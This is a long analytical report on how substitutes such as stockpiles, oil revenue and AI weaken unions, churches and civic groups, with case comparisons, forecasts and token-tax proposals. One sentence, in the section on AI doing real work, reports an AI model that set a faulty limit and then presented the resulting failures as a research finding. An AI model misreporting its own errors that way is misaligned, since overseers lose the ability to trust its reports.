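AI can also help officials consult real people. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool identified nearly the same themes as human readers. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that drafts a common statement from the written opinions of a group. Participants preferred its drafts to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Both tools depend on people taking part, but whoever runs them can influence which opinions the summary emphasises.

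### What small groups could gain

AI writing tools also help people who previously struggled to take part. A tenants' group can translate a leaflet into five languages or draft a response to a 200-page plan without hiring a lawyer. In Britain, Hannah and Paul George spent hundreds of hours fighting a planning application near their home, then built Objector, a service that finds grounds for an objection and writes the letter. Critics fear that it will overwhelm planning offices, though the people using it are real residents. SB 1159 allows such help, including for people with disabilities, as long as nobody sends far more than an ordinary person would.

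AI writing tools may also help large organisations, so small groups will not necessarily catch up. Small groups gain most where officials must answer an argument on its merits, and least where officials count messages.

If officials trust letters less, they may rely more on evidence that is harder to fake, such as the town meetings and opinion polls that Kreps and Kriner suggest. But online polls can be faked too. Sean Westwood showed in 2025 that an AI respondent could pass 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks. Verifiable membership may therefore become more valuable. A union whose 5,000 members pay dues and vote in a secret ballot can prove that they exist, and a strike vote also indicates how much they care.

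Citizens' assemblies are another safeguard, because the organisers choose members by lot and nobody can flood an assembly with invented participants. But they help churches and unions less than they help the public as a whole, because members speak for themselves and a government can consult an assembly instead of an association.

Attendance at a meeting can be faked, though less easily than an email. In 2017 a contractor working for the power company Entergy paid actors about $60 each to attend New Orleans council hearings and support a new power station. At that price, 1,000 supporters would cost $60,000, compared with a few dollars for 1,000 AI-written letters. Meetings also exclude many people who work in the evening, care for children or cannot easily travel. If officials give more weight to people who attend, those who can't could lose some of the influence that AI had made easier for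 them to exercise.

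## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all nine cases below, an employer, a government or a politician found, or tried to find, another source for something that people had supplied. The cases differ in how this weakens an organisation. Stockpiled coal, for example, has a different effect from machine-written letters. The last column describes the organisation's ability to win concessions, which can remain strong while membership falls.

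| Case | What people could withhold | Substitute | Bottleneck left? | Main funding | Legal rights | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coal miners | Coal | Stockpiles, oil, imports | Yes, at power stations | Members' dues | Right to strike, narrower after 1980 | Gained in 1972–74, lost in 1985 |
| Gulf merchants and workers | Taxes, labour | Oil revenue, migrants, foreign troops | Yes, in the oilfields | Trade, then state contracts (merchants); wages (workers) | Few, apart from Kuwait's parliament | Mostly lost |
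| Iran's oil workers, merchants and clergy | Oil, trade, obedience | Soldiers and foreign staff, but too few | Yes, throughout the oil industry | Religious dues, merchants' gifts | Almost none | Gained in 1979, then mostly lost |
| American telephone and dock workers | Calls; cargo handling | Automatic switches; containers | Telephones: little; docks: yes | Members' dues | Right to strike | Telephones: lost; docks: kept |
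| American veterans' groups and federations | Military service; election work | Missiles; advertising and direct mail | Yes, for recruits | Members' dues | Votes, benefits set by law | Veterans kept benefits; most federations lost |
| Churches | Charity, public approval | Public welfare | Yes, for religious authority | Donations; church tax in Germany | Varied by country | Often kept, despite fewer members |
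| Unions bargaining over AI | Scripts, performances, hotel work | Generative AI, replicas, machines | Mostly yes, so far | Members' dues | Right to strike, contracts | Gained limits on AI |
| Construction unions and residents | Skilled work; consent to build | Non-union labour; other towns | Yes, until building ends | Dues; volunteers' time | Contracts; local votes | Gained, perhaps briefly |
| Groups that write and canvass | Letters; volunteer work | AI-written messages, AI callers | Yes, for votes | Dues, donations | Right to comment and petition | Unclear |

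The bottleneck column matches the outcomes better than the other columns do, though not perfectly. Saudi strikers lost even though they worked at a bottleneck. By 1971 American telephone workers mostly no longer worked at one, but they still won a good settlement because AT&T could expect to recover the cost from its customers.

Strikers' legal rights were a poor guide to whether their strikes worked. Iran's strikers had almost no rights but helped to bring down a government, while American telephone workers kept a protected right to strike even as their strikes stopped fewer and fewer calls. Reddy (2021) argues in *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike* that the effect of legal limits on American strikes has always depended on the wider political economy. Rights made more difference to what happened after a dispute. Norway's offshore strikers still had a union afterwards, while Saudi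 Arabia's strikers did not.

Most of the groups that won had money the other side did not control, but so did several that lost. Organisation was more consistently present among the winners. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Trade Unions in Transformation*, a comparison of union campaigns in several countries, found that members' collective organisation was a precondition for success in every case. Damaging a company's image or complaining to an international body could add pressure but could not replace that organisation.

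Nine cases are too few to separate this many conditions, especially since several of them usually changed together. Pairs of similar cases help more.

### Four pairs of similar cases

The British miners' strikes of 1974 and 1984 come closest to a controlled comparison, because the union, the employer and the fuel were the same. By 1984 the government had a much better fallback in its stockpile and extra oil, but it also benefited from divisions among the miners, police preparations and the time of year.

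The miners' demands also differed. In 1974 they wanted more pay, which a government could find the money for. In 1984 they wanted to keep pits open, and agreeing to that would have ended the coal board's plan for the industry. Heath held an election during the 1974 strike, while Thatcher had won one by a large margin nine months before the 1984 strike began. These differences help explain why Thatcher's government wanted to hold out for the year that the stockpile allowed.

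Job losses were a poor predictor of which American workers kept their power. The number of Bell System operators fell by 43 per cent between 1967 and 1981. New York lost more than 85 per cent of its registered dockworkers between the mid-1950s and the early 2000s, yet their union could still close the port. Their position at a bottleneck explains much of this, but union hiring halls and the employers' lack of spare managers also helped.

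Saudi and Iranian oil workers both produced most of their king's income, but only the Iranians cut it off. Foreign staff could not keep Iran's oil industry running, merchants and clerics supported the strikers' families, and the army was starting to break up. The Iranians also struck during a national uprising, whereas the Saudis had struck more than twenty years earlier, mainly over pay and conditions. Because the cases differ in so many ways, they show only that working in the oil industry was not enough by itself to let workers cut off a king's income.

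Before oil, Norway had a parliament, universal suffrage and strong unions, while Kuwait had a few merchant families who had twice organised against the ruler. But Kuwait also depended far more on oil, and fuel exports made up more than three times as large a share of its output as of Norway's. Norway was also already rich when the oil came, and no neighbour claimed its territory. Norway's older institutions probably protected its people, but nobody knows whether those institutions would have survived an oil income on Kuwait's scale.

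### Workers in uprisings around the world

Larger studies avoid some of these problems by comparing many movements at once. Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019), in *Who Revolts?*, recorded which social group dominated each major movement against a government between 1900 and 2006. Their summary for general readers, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), reports that movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than any other kind, and that democracy was more likely to follow them than to emerge where there was no mass movement. Peasant movements rarely led to democracy. The result for workers was "very robust", while the evidence for the urban middle classes was mixed.

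The link was stronger in urban societies and in recent decades, so industrial workers still mattered politically at the end of the twentieth century, even though machines had been replacing them for generations.

Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2018), in *Striking it Free?*, studied national trade unions in campaigns of civil resistance, which are organised but largely unarmed efforts to change a government. They expected unions to add leverage, because the state partly depends on their members, and resilience, because a national body with strong local branches is hard to break up. The results fit both ideas. Campaigns that unions joined were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail and more likely to lead to democracy later. A campaign's size predicted only short-term success.

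Some of the most detailed figures come from Africa. In *Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy*, Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite (2022) used data on 1,426 organisations that took part in attempts to change governments between 1990 and 2015. They scored democracy from 0 to 1 and calculated the share of organisations in each uprising that were unions, professional associations or religious bodies.

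| Comparison | Difference in later democracy score |
|---|---|
| Half the organisations are of these three kinds, rather than none | +0.054 |
| These organisations are 15 years old, rather than new | +0.04 |
| At least one has an alliance with a political party | −0.016 |
| At least one has a leader who held high state office | −0.016 |

The first difference is about half of the 0.1-point rise that the study uses to mark a country as democratising. This difference can grow over time because each year's score depends partly on the previous year's. The measure is crude because it counts a small bar association the same as a union with a million members. The study also relies on news agencies to identify who took part, so it probably misses small groups.

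Pinckney and colleagues tested the three kinds of organisation separately and found that each had a positive effect. The need for labour alone does not easily explain this, because a mosque or church cannot usually stop an economy. Pinckney and colleagues' explanation is that people who work or worship together trust one another and can mobilise again if a new government breaks its promises. These organisations also do not expect to govern, so they have less to gain from a new dictatorship. In Tunisia, the main union federation called general strikes in 2013, when political murders threatened the transition that had begun in 2011. Unions also helped to defeat a coup in Burkina Faso in 2015.

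Alliances with parties can undo this advantage. Zambia's main union federation supported a new party in 1991 because a former union leader, Frederick Chiluba, led it. Once in office, his government fiercely opposed the federation. Iran is an exception to the finding about religious bodies, since its clerics took power themselves.

Workers may achieve more with allies from other classes. Dahlum (2023), in *Joining forces*, studied campaigns between 1900 and 2013 and found that socially diverse movements were more likely to overthrow authoritarian governments and establish democratic institutions, whatever their size. She gives the example of El Salvador, where peasants rose largely alone against the president in 1932 and failed, but a strike by workers, public employees, peasants and the middle classes overthrew him in 1944. A broad movement can disrupt more parts of the economy, and its members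 are more likely to have relatives among the soldiers, as Iran's demonstrators did.

These studies support the claim that organised workers help to win democracy, but none of them measures whether the government could have replaced the workers who stopped work. The claim that machines would take this power away therefore rests mainly on the individual cases.

### Did unions join movements that were already winning?

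Union leaders who call a strike too early may go to prison, so they have good reason to wait until a government looks weak. If they wait, unions will appear in successful uprisings even when they contribute little. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* raises a similar problem about protest in general. Researchers cannot easily measure a threat of revolution, and counting protests instead can mislead them because something else, such as an economic crisis, may cause both the protests and the reforms.

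The researchers tried to deal with this. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study by Dahlum and colleagues, checked whether its results held after accounting for the conditions that produce opposition campaigns, and reported that the result for industrial workers was particularly robust. Pinckney and colleagues simulated a hidden cause to see how strong it would have to be to remove their result. It would have to predict a country's democracy score about as well as the country's own earlier score does, which is a demanding standard.

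They could not rule out that unions and churches act when these groups expect democracy to come. They doubt it, because uprisings are chaotic and party politicians should be at least as good at predicting the outcome as unions and churches are. Iran supports this doubt, since American intelligence analysts still expected the shah to survive after the oil strikes had begun. The strikers joined a movement that was already large but not sure to win.

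Another approach measures the jobs people hold rather than the protests they join. *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019) summarises the sociologist Adaner Usmani's research on dozens of countries over much of the modern period. The larger the share of working-age people in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, the more democratic a country tended to become. Strong landlords had the opposite effect. Few people take a factory job because they expect a revolution, so this measure largely avoids the problem of unions joining protests late. But industrial growth changes much else in a country that could also affect democracy, and factory jobs make damaging strikes possible but don't guarantee them.

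### Money as well as labour

Workers need money to live on during a strike, even when the government depends on their labour, and their allies need money to print leaflets and hire lawyers. The political scientist Lucan Way argues that such opposition is weaker where the state controls most of the economy. People with public jobs or benefits can lose them if they protest, and business owners who need licences and contracts have reason not to fund the government's opponents. According to CDDRL's *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism* (2026), a summary of a talk Way gave at Stanford, between 2000 and 2021 autocracies made up about 70 per cent of poor countries, 80 per cent of the most state-dominated economies and 90 per cent of oil states.

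*Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* (Sinanoglu, Way and Levitsky, 2025) describes how business owners supported the opposition in Mexico and Ukraine. In Mexico, they backed the main opposition party for two decades before it won the presidency in 2000. In Ukraine in 2004, they paid for thousands of video cameras to record electoral fraud, and for protesters' tents, heaters and food. In Russia, by contrast, the government jailed the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky after he began to fund opposition parties, and other business leaders did almost nothing. By the mid-2000s, the Russian opposition was short of money and struggled to operate across the country.

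Way concedes that autocrats often take over companies after they come to power, so the figures partly reflect an effect of dictatorship rather than a cause. Private wealth does not reliably favour democracy. Sinanoglu and colleagues note that big business backed dictators in Germany in the early 1930s and in Latin America during the Cold War. They still think that government control of business is a more direct threat than business control of government. That may be true of elections, but a union's main opponent is often a private employer.

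Opponents of a government seem to need both labour that it cannot easily replace and money that it cannot easily cut off, which a simple bargaining model does not explain. Iran's merchants and believers paid to keep the oil strike going, while Kuwait's merchants became less independent once their wealth came from the ruler's contracts. Union members pay their dues out of wages, so if machines take their jobs, the union loses money as well as leverage.

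### The problem of selection

Most of these cases attracted attention because somebody visibly replaced, or tried to replace, what members supplied. They are useful for studying how substitution works, but not for estimating how often it causes an institution to decline. A fair sample would also include organisations that shrank without any substitute, and workers who lost their jobs to machines before they ever formed a union.

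Most declines in membership seem to have causes other than AI, such as the growth of non-union jobs in Britain and deaths among an unusually active generation in the United States. American churches also lost many of their members before chatbots were widely used.

A broader sample of disputes gives some support to the bottleneck idea. Bailey (2023), in *Worker-led dissent in the age of austerity*, examined more than 150 prominent British disputes between 2010 and 2019. Standard national disputes led by the main unions mostly did not achieve the workers' aims. Transport disputes did better, as one would expect, since many people rely on transport to get to work. But local campaigns and small independent unions also did better, often without any obvious bottleneck. The sample leaves out disputes that attracted little notice, including those that employers settled early because they feared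 a strike.

### What would count against the thesis

The claim that substitutes reduce bargaining power would be wrong, or at least unimportant, if workers whom machines could replace won as much by striking as similar workers they could not replace. Researchers could test this by choosing occupations before the machines arrive and tracking all of them, including any that are never automated. Feigenbaum and Gross compared American cities in this way to study telephone operators' jobs, and a similar study could compare strike settlements.

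Timing also helps test whether a substitute caused an institution to lose influence, since the substitute must have appeared before the loss. Many American federations lost influence after television and direct mail appeared but before AI did, so only the older substitutes could have caused the loss.

Groups should also regain influence when the other side needs them again. Kuwait's merchants did when oil revenue fell, but this did not happen consistently across the Gulf.

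The idea of a bottleneck could make the thesis impossible to disprove, because if a union keeps its power after automation, someone can nearly always find a remaining task that explains why. A fair test needs a prediction made before the outcome is known. For example, the Atlantic dockworkers' contract expires in September 2030. If employers could by then move containers from ship to truck without union members, the thesis predicts that a strike would win a much smaller rise than the 62 per cent of 2024, after allowing for inflation and the state of trade. If the dockworkers won just as much anyway, their power must have come from something else, such as politicians' support.

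## Forecasts of an economy and a state that need few people

A dockworkers' strike in 2030 would test the effect of replacing workers with AI in only one industry. Some researchers expect AI to replace people in most industries, the civil service and the army at around the same time. They argue that employers and governments would then have little reason to make concessions to ordinary people.

### The argument

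Kulveit and colleagues begin their case for gradual disempowerment by observing that economies and states currently serve people fairly well. They see two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human work and judgement, so a government that ruins its people eventually fails too. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence on people protects them more than elections do, and is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

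The full argument needs four premises:

1. Governments and employers make concessions largely because they need people's work, taxes and service.
2. AI will become able to supply most of what they need at a lower cost.
3. Competition will push companies and states to use it, even if their leaders would prefer not to.
4. Votes, laws and public sympathy will not protect people for long once nobody needs them.

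Unions, churches and associations matter to the first premise because they use the economy's and the state's need for people to win concessions, as Britain's miners did in 1974. They also matter to the last premise, since they are among the few bodies that could defend an election or a court after their members had lost their economic importance. But many of them depend on dues and gifts that members pay out of wages, so they would have less money for that defence when members most needed it.

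Competition can bring about this outcome without anyone intending it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to one that does not, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. A government that taxes AI to support unemployed people gains power over them, because they depend on its payments and it no longer needs their work.

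The "intelligence curse", a term from 2025, is a narrower version of the argument about revenue. Its proponents think governments build schools, and companies pay good salaries, because capable people earn money for them. AI that could do most work would remove that incentive. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In the average OECD country, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of it in 2022. A much higher share would be a warning sign.

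Von Knebel argues that democracies have lasted because they have tended to grow faster than dictatorships, win more of their wars and make better use of information. AI could reduce all these advantages, for instance by letting a dictator's planners handle the mass of data that overwhelmed Soviet planners. He considers two routes to autocracy most plausible. Rising inequality could give the rich more to lose from redistribution while they need workers less, or automated weapons could mean that rulers no longer depend on large armies.

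He deliberately focuses his review on democracies that rulers conceded, so it offers little evidence about uprisings in which unions were important, such as Poland's. He also warns that modern democracy is so young that there are few cases to learn from.

### Soldiers, police and officials

Security forces restrain a government in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Soldiers may overthrow a government that harms them or their families too badly, or stand aside while others do, as Iran's army did in 1979. They can also refuse particular orders.

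Automated weapons could weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance could help the police find organisers before a protest begins. Such surveillance would especially harm unions and churches, which need to meet and plan in private. AI could also replace the officials who collect taxes and issue permits. Kulveit and colleagues note that these systems, if rulers can control them, would not take bribes, build up a following or object on grounds of conscience.

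The technology might also help a government's opponents. Von Knebel cites a prediction that autonomous weapons will spread to groups outside government within two decades. Their spread could make rulers more afraid of revolt, but it would also arm terrorists and do little for a union whose strength comes from peaceful strikes.

Developers could train a military system to refuse unlawful orders. But the people who control the system could retrain it, and they don't have that control over a soldier's conscience.

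### A state that taxes AI profits

Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, 60 of them from taxes on wages. Wage income then halves while the tax rates on it stay the same. The invented figures below show how the result depends on what the state collects from AI profits.

| Situation | Wage taxes | Taxes on AI profits | Other revenue | Total | Share from wages | Revenue without wage taxes |
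|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Wages halve, AI profits go untaxed | 30 | 0 | 40 | 70 | 43% | 40 |
| Wages halve, modest tax on AI profits | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Wages halve, large tax on AI profits | 30 | 60 | 40 | 130 | 23% | 100 |

The last column shows the state's fallback, V0 in the bargaining model. Automation alone leaves it at 40, and the poorer state still badly needs its remaining wage taxes. Taxing AI profits replaces lost revenue, but it also raises the fallback to 70 or 100, which makes the state less dependent on its workers. In the bottom row, the state could lose all its wage taxes and still have as much revenue as it started with.

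The table understates how much the state depends on wage earners, because other revenue includes sales taxes, which people pay mostly out of their wages. But the example also leaves out the support the state would probably have to give people who had lost their jobs. If that support cost 20 units, wage earners as a group would contribute only 10 more than the state paid to the unemployed.

A government could also tax the remaining wages more heavily, up to a point. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national output:

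(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how sensitive the taxable wage base is to taxation. If ε is 1 and labour's share halves from 60 to 30 per cent, the ceiling on what the state can raise from it falls by less than half, from 37.5 to about 23 per cent of output.

### Which tasks AI can do

Evidence about tasks, jobs and national income can support different conclusions. An accountant may hand half of her tasks to AI and keep her job. One company may cut its accountants while others hire more. Employment can also hold steady while profits grow faster than pay, which lowers labour's share of national income.

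AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own products. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up research at the company that makes Claude. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

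Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the effect on researchers must be larger, because computing power also limits progress and doubling the overall pace therefore takes much more than twice the research effort. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she puts the gain at very roughly ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff reported informally. Neither figure measures what Anthropic could do without those staff. A tool that multiplies what researchers achieve may even strengthen their bargaining position while the company still needs them.

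*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

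Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October met 65 per cent of the requirements. The researchers still count this as failure because a person has to find and correct the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had already dropped one task, making simple charts, because AI could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Newer models followed in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

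Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of work, asking people to judge AI's performance on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found steady improvement across most tasks rather than sudden leaps in a few. Steady improvement gives unions time to negotiate, but if many occupations change together, displaced workers have fewer other occupations to move into.

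AI has already replaced some human labour in ordinary workplaces. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans. A fifth said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team had once given to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1 per cent.

### What has happened to jobs

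SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. But workers may not know why an employer dismissed them, and the 3 per cent figure excludes people whom employers never hired.

Hiring is where the clearest signs of substitution have appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to compare young Americans in occupations that AI affects strongly with those in other occupations. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the others, after accounting for changes at individual companies. Experienced workers saw no such fall. (Irwin and colleagues misreport this as a 16 per cent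 rise in unemployment.)

The researchers revised the study in August 2026. 冷眸's (2026) Chinese-language account of the revision, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, reports that by a simpler measure the gap had widened from about 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. The gap came mostly from reduced hiring. It shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

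Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers or other groups. This does not contradict the payroll study, because graduates who cannot find work in an exposed occupation may take another job and so not be unemployed.

Reduced hiring can weaken a union without causing a dispute. Most contracts protect people who already have jobs, as the 1960 agreement protected registered dockworkers. If an employer stops hiring, the union shrinks as its members retire, and nobody has a dismissal to challenge.

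### The labour share

Labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, by Kulveit and colleagues' measure. A narrower official measure, which leaves out farms and government, fell to 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT. The economist Matthew Rognlie showed that much of the earlier rise in capital's share went to housing and companies' profit margins, not to machines. The labour share therefore offers no clear evidence yet that AI is replacing workers, though a continued fall would greatly affect the state's revenue.

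### Forecasts of tasks and jobs

The forecasts below come from Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the World Economic Forum, Goldman Sachs and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Two more come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI.

| Date | Forecaster | Subject | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
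| October 2023 | AI researchers | Tasks | Even chance by 2047 that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| October 2023 | AI researchers | Occupations | Even chance by 2116 that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply |
| 2024 | Acemoglu | Tasks | AI profitably takes over or assists with about 5% of tasks within ten years |
| January 2025 | World Economic Forum | Jobs | 170 million jobs created and 92 million lost worldwide by 2030, from all causes |
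| May 2025 | Amodei | Jobs | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years |
| August 2025 | Goldman Sachs | Jobs | 6–7% of American workers lose their jobs if employers adopt AI widely |
| August 2025 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Jobs | American employment grows by 3.1% between 2024 and 2034 |
| February 2026 | Suleyman | Tasks | AI can do most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months |

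The forecasts vary widely, partly because of their wording. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, yet AI researchers' dates for the two are 69 years apart. Company leaders have an interest in impressing investors, but they also see unreleased models. Most of these forecasts predate METR's finding that AI is accelerating AI research. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation.

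Some early warnings have not come true. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, worried that graduates entering the workforce in 2026 could face their highest unemployment in years even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu, who quote him, found no such spike in their figures for that summer. But Amodei's forecast runs until 2030.

Forecasts of the labour share for specific dates are rarer, because most economists offer scenarios. In Korinek and Donghyun Suh's 2024 scenarios, AI takes either five or twenty years to learn to do everything people can do. Wages rise at first, while the remaining human tasks are scarce, and then collapse before automation is complete. Acemoglu expected AI to move some income from labour to capital, but much less than these scenarios imply. Estimates of AI's effect on world output range from 1 to 45 per cent, according to a White House report cited by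 Irwin and colleagues.

### How far AI resembles oil

The comparison with rentier states depends on who receives the income. Unlike oil states, American AI companies sell largely to customers at home, and their income goes first to private owners. Those owners could fund a government's opponents, as business owners did in Mexico, or they could become its closest allies.

Most countries would not receive the rent. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) distinguishes countries that own AI, such as the United States, from countries that import it, such as Britain. An importing country pays licence fees abroad, so it loses taxable wages without gaining new revenue. Its state would be poor and would still need its workers, as in the second row of the worked example.

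An oil state can sell to foreigners even if its own people are poor, but AI companies need customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output. If most households lost their wages, they would buy less of what AI produced. Companies as a group would then have a reason to keep people solvent, but no single company would gain much by giving its former staff money to spend. Companies, governments and rich people could also buy more from one another, which might reduce the need for ordinary consumers as well as workers.

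The most reassuring difference is that AI is also arriving in countries that are already democratic, as Norway was when it found oil. But Norway's government still needed nurses, teachers, soldiers and taxpayers, because oil did not make them replaceable.

AI could be worse than oil because it could make a government even less dependent on its people. Oil revenue paid for the shah of Iran's soldiers and officials, but he still needed people to do those jobs. A government with capable AI might need neither taxes nor human soldiers, and AI does not run out as an oilfield does.

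AI wealth may affect politics differently from oil wealth because it is easier to move. Von Knebel draws on the political scientist Carles Boix, who argued that the rich tolerate democracy more readily when they can move their wealth out of reach of high taxes. Oil and data centres have to stay where they are, but a company can transfer ownership of an AI model to another country on paper. On Boix's reasoning, this makes AI owners less afraid of voters than the rulers of oil states are, but it also leaves voters with less to tax.

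### Votes without work

The treatment of pensioners and veterans counts against the claim that governments look after only the people they need. People without jobs can still vote, and politicians in most democracies are reluctant to cut pensions even though retired people do little paid work. American veterans kept their benefits long after the draft ended.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to write laws and advise on policy, and citizens might struggle to understand the results. A government would also risk less by restricting civil liberties if it no longer had to fear a general strike. Pensioners today live among people who still work and serve in the army, and who could help defend an election.

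Neither side has direct evidence, because no government has yet been able to do without most of its people. The record of oil states such as Kuwait suggests that the danger is greatest where elections are already weak. In an established democracy, the vote could protect people for a long time, especially if unions and churches still helped them use it together.

### Owning capital and doing work that people want

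People who lose their wages could live on income from capital, through shares, pensions or a public fund. In the United States, however, the richest 10% of households own around 90% of all shares. Small shareholders also have less leverage than workers who can hold up a company's operations by striking, since selling their shares in protest barely affects the company.

Demand for human workers may persist even if machines can do the same work. Parents may want a human teacher for their children, and believers a human priest. Proponents of the intelligence curse argument answer that somebody must still pay the teacher, and that governments would lose their economic reason to fund schools. That assumes governments fund schools mainly for the economic return. Parents with votes would surely demand schools anyway, and a church does not need government money to pay its priest. It is less clear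 whether such work could employ most people at good wages, since the people paying for it would also need an income.

### Slow organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that human and organisational change, more than technical ability, will determine how fast it affects society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work, where Epoch's models also struggled. They urge institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, which would take longer than the fastest forecasts allow.

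The slow spread of automatic telephone exchanges supports their view that adoption will be slow. But as the operators found, slow adoption can preserve jobs for longer than it preserves bargaining power. New companies built around AI may also take business from slower ones, as the port of Felixstowe did from London's docks.

This objection weakens forecasts for the next five years more than it weakens the argument as a whole. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, unions and associations have time to negotiate while employers still need their members, as Harry Bridges did before most containers arrived.

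### Token taxes

In the average OECD country, taxes take about a third of what an employer spends on a worker. If AI does the same job, that money becomes profit, which governments tax much less. A token tax would recover some of the difference. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies often charge by the token.

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of the price, so a 10 per cent tax would add ten cents to each dollar of use. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. If they could not, they would apply a standard rate for that type of model, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. Countries would collect the tax where people used the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive money.

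Wossnig describes several similar proposals from American politicians and business leaders. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed a 10 per cent surcharge, close to the employer's payroll tax rate, with the proceeds reserved for displaced workers. Amodei suggested taking 3 per cent of the revenue from model use.

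Dave Friedman objected to Cuban's plan on the grounds that AI companies decide what counts as a token and could lower their tax by using fewer, larger ones. He added that the price per token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, tokens that cost $10 would cost 5 cents a year later, and a fixed tax of $1 on them would rise from 10 per cent of their price to twenty times their price. A percentage tax avoids both problems. Friedman also objected that taxing only domestic companies would favour foreign ones, and a percentage tax would answer this only if the government also taxed imported AI.

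Irwin and colleagues' version would tax only final consumers and exempt business customers, to avoid discouraging investment. This gap matters more for workers, because an insurance company that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no token tax on its AI use. Irwin and colleagues leave another problem, companies that run models on their own computers, for future research.

Wossnig used a computer simulation of an automated economy to compare taxes. In a country that imported AI, taxes on tokens, robots and company profits largely missed the money going to foreign owners, which was about an eighth of national output in his cautious scenario. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country, or on licence fees as they left it, worked better. In a country that owned the AI, wealth taxes sharply reduced inequality. Wossnig acknowledges that these results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but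 they show why a tax that suits the United States might fail in Britain.

Even a well-designed token tax would help the state's budget more than workers' bargaining power. It could pay for retraining or benefits, but it would also raise the state's fallback (what it gets without a deal), as in the worked example. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, but a later government could still repeal the benefits.

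### Shared ownership

A government can cut the public's share of a resource, as Alaska's did. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999, when politicians asked to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, about 83 per cent of voters said no. But in 2016 the governor roughly halved the dividend to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Residents could vote against the officials responsible, but they had nothing to withhold from the state to put pressure on it.

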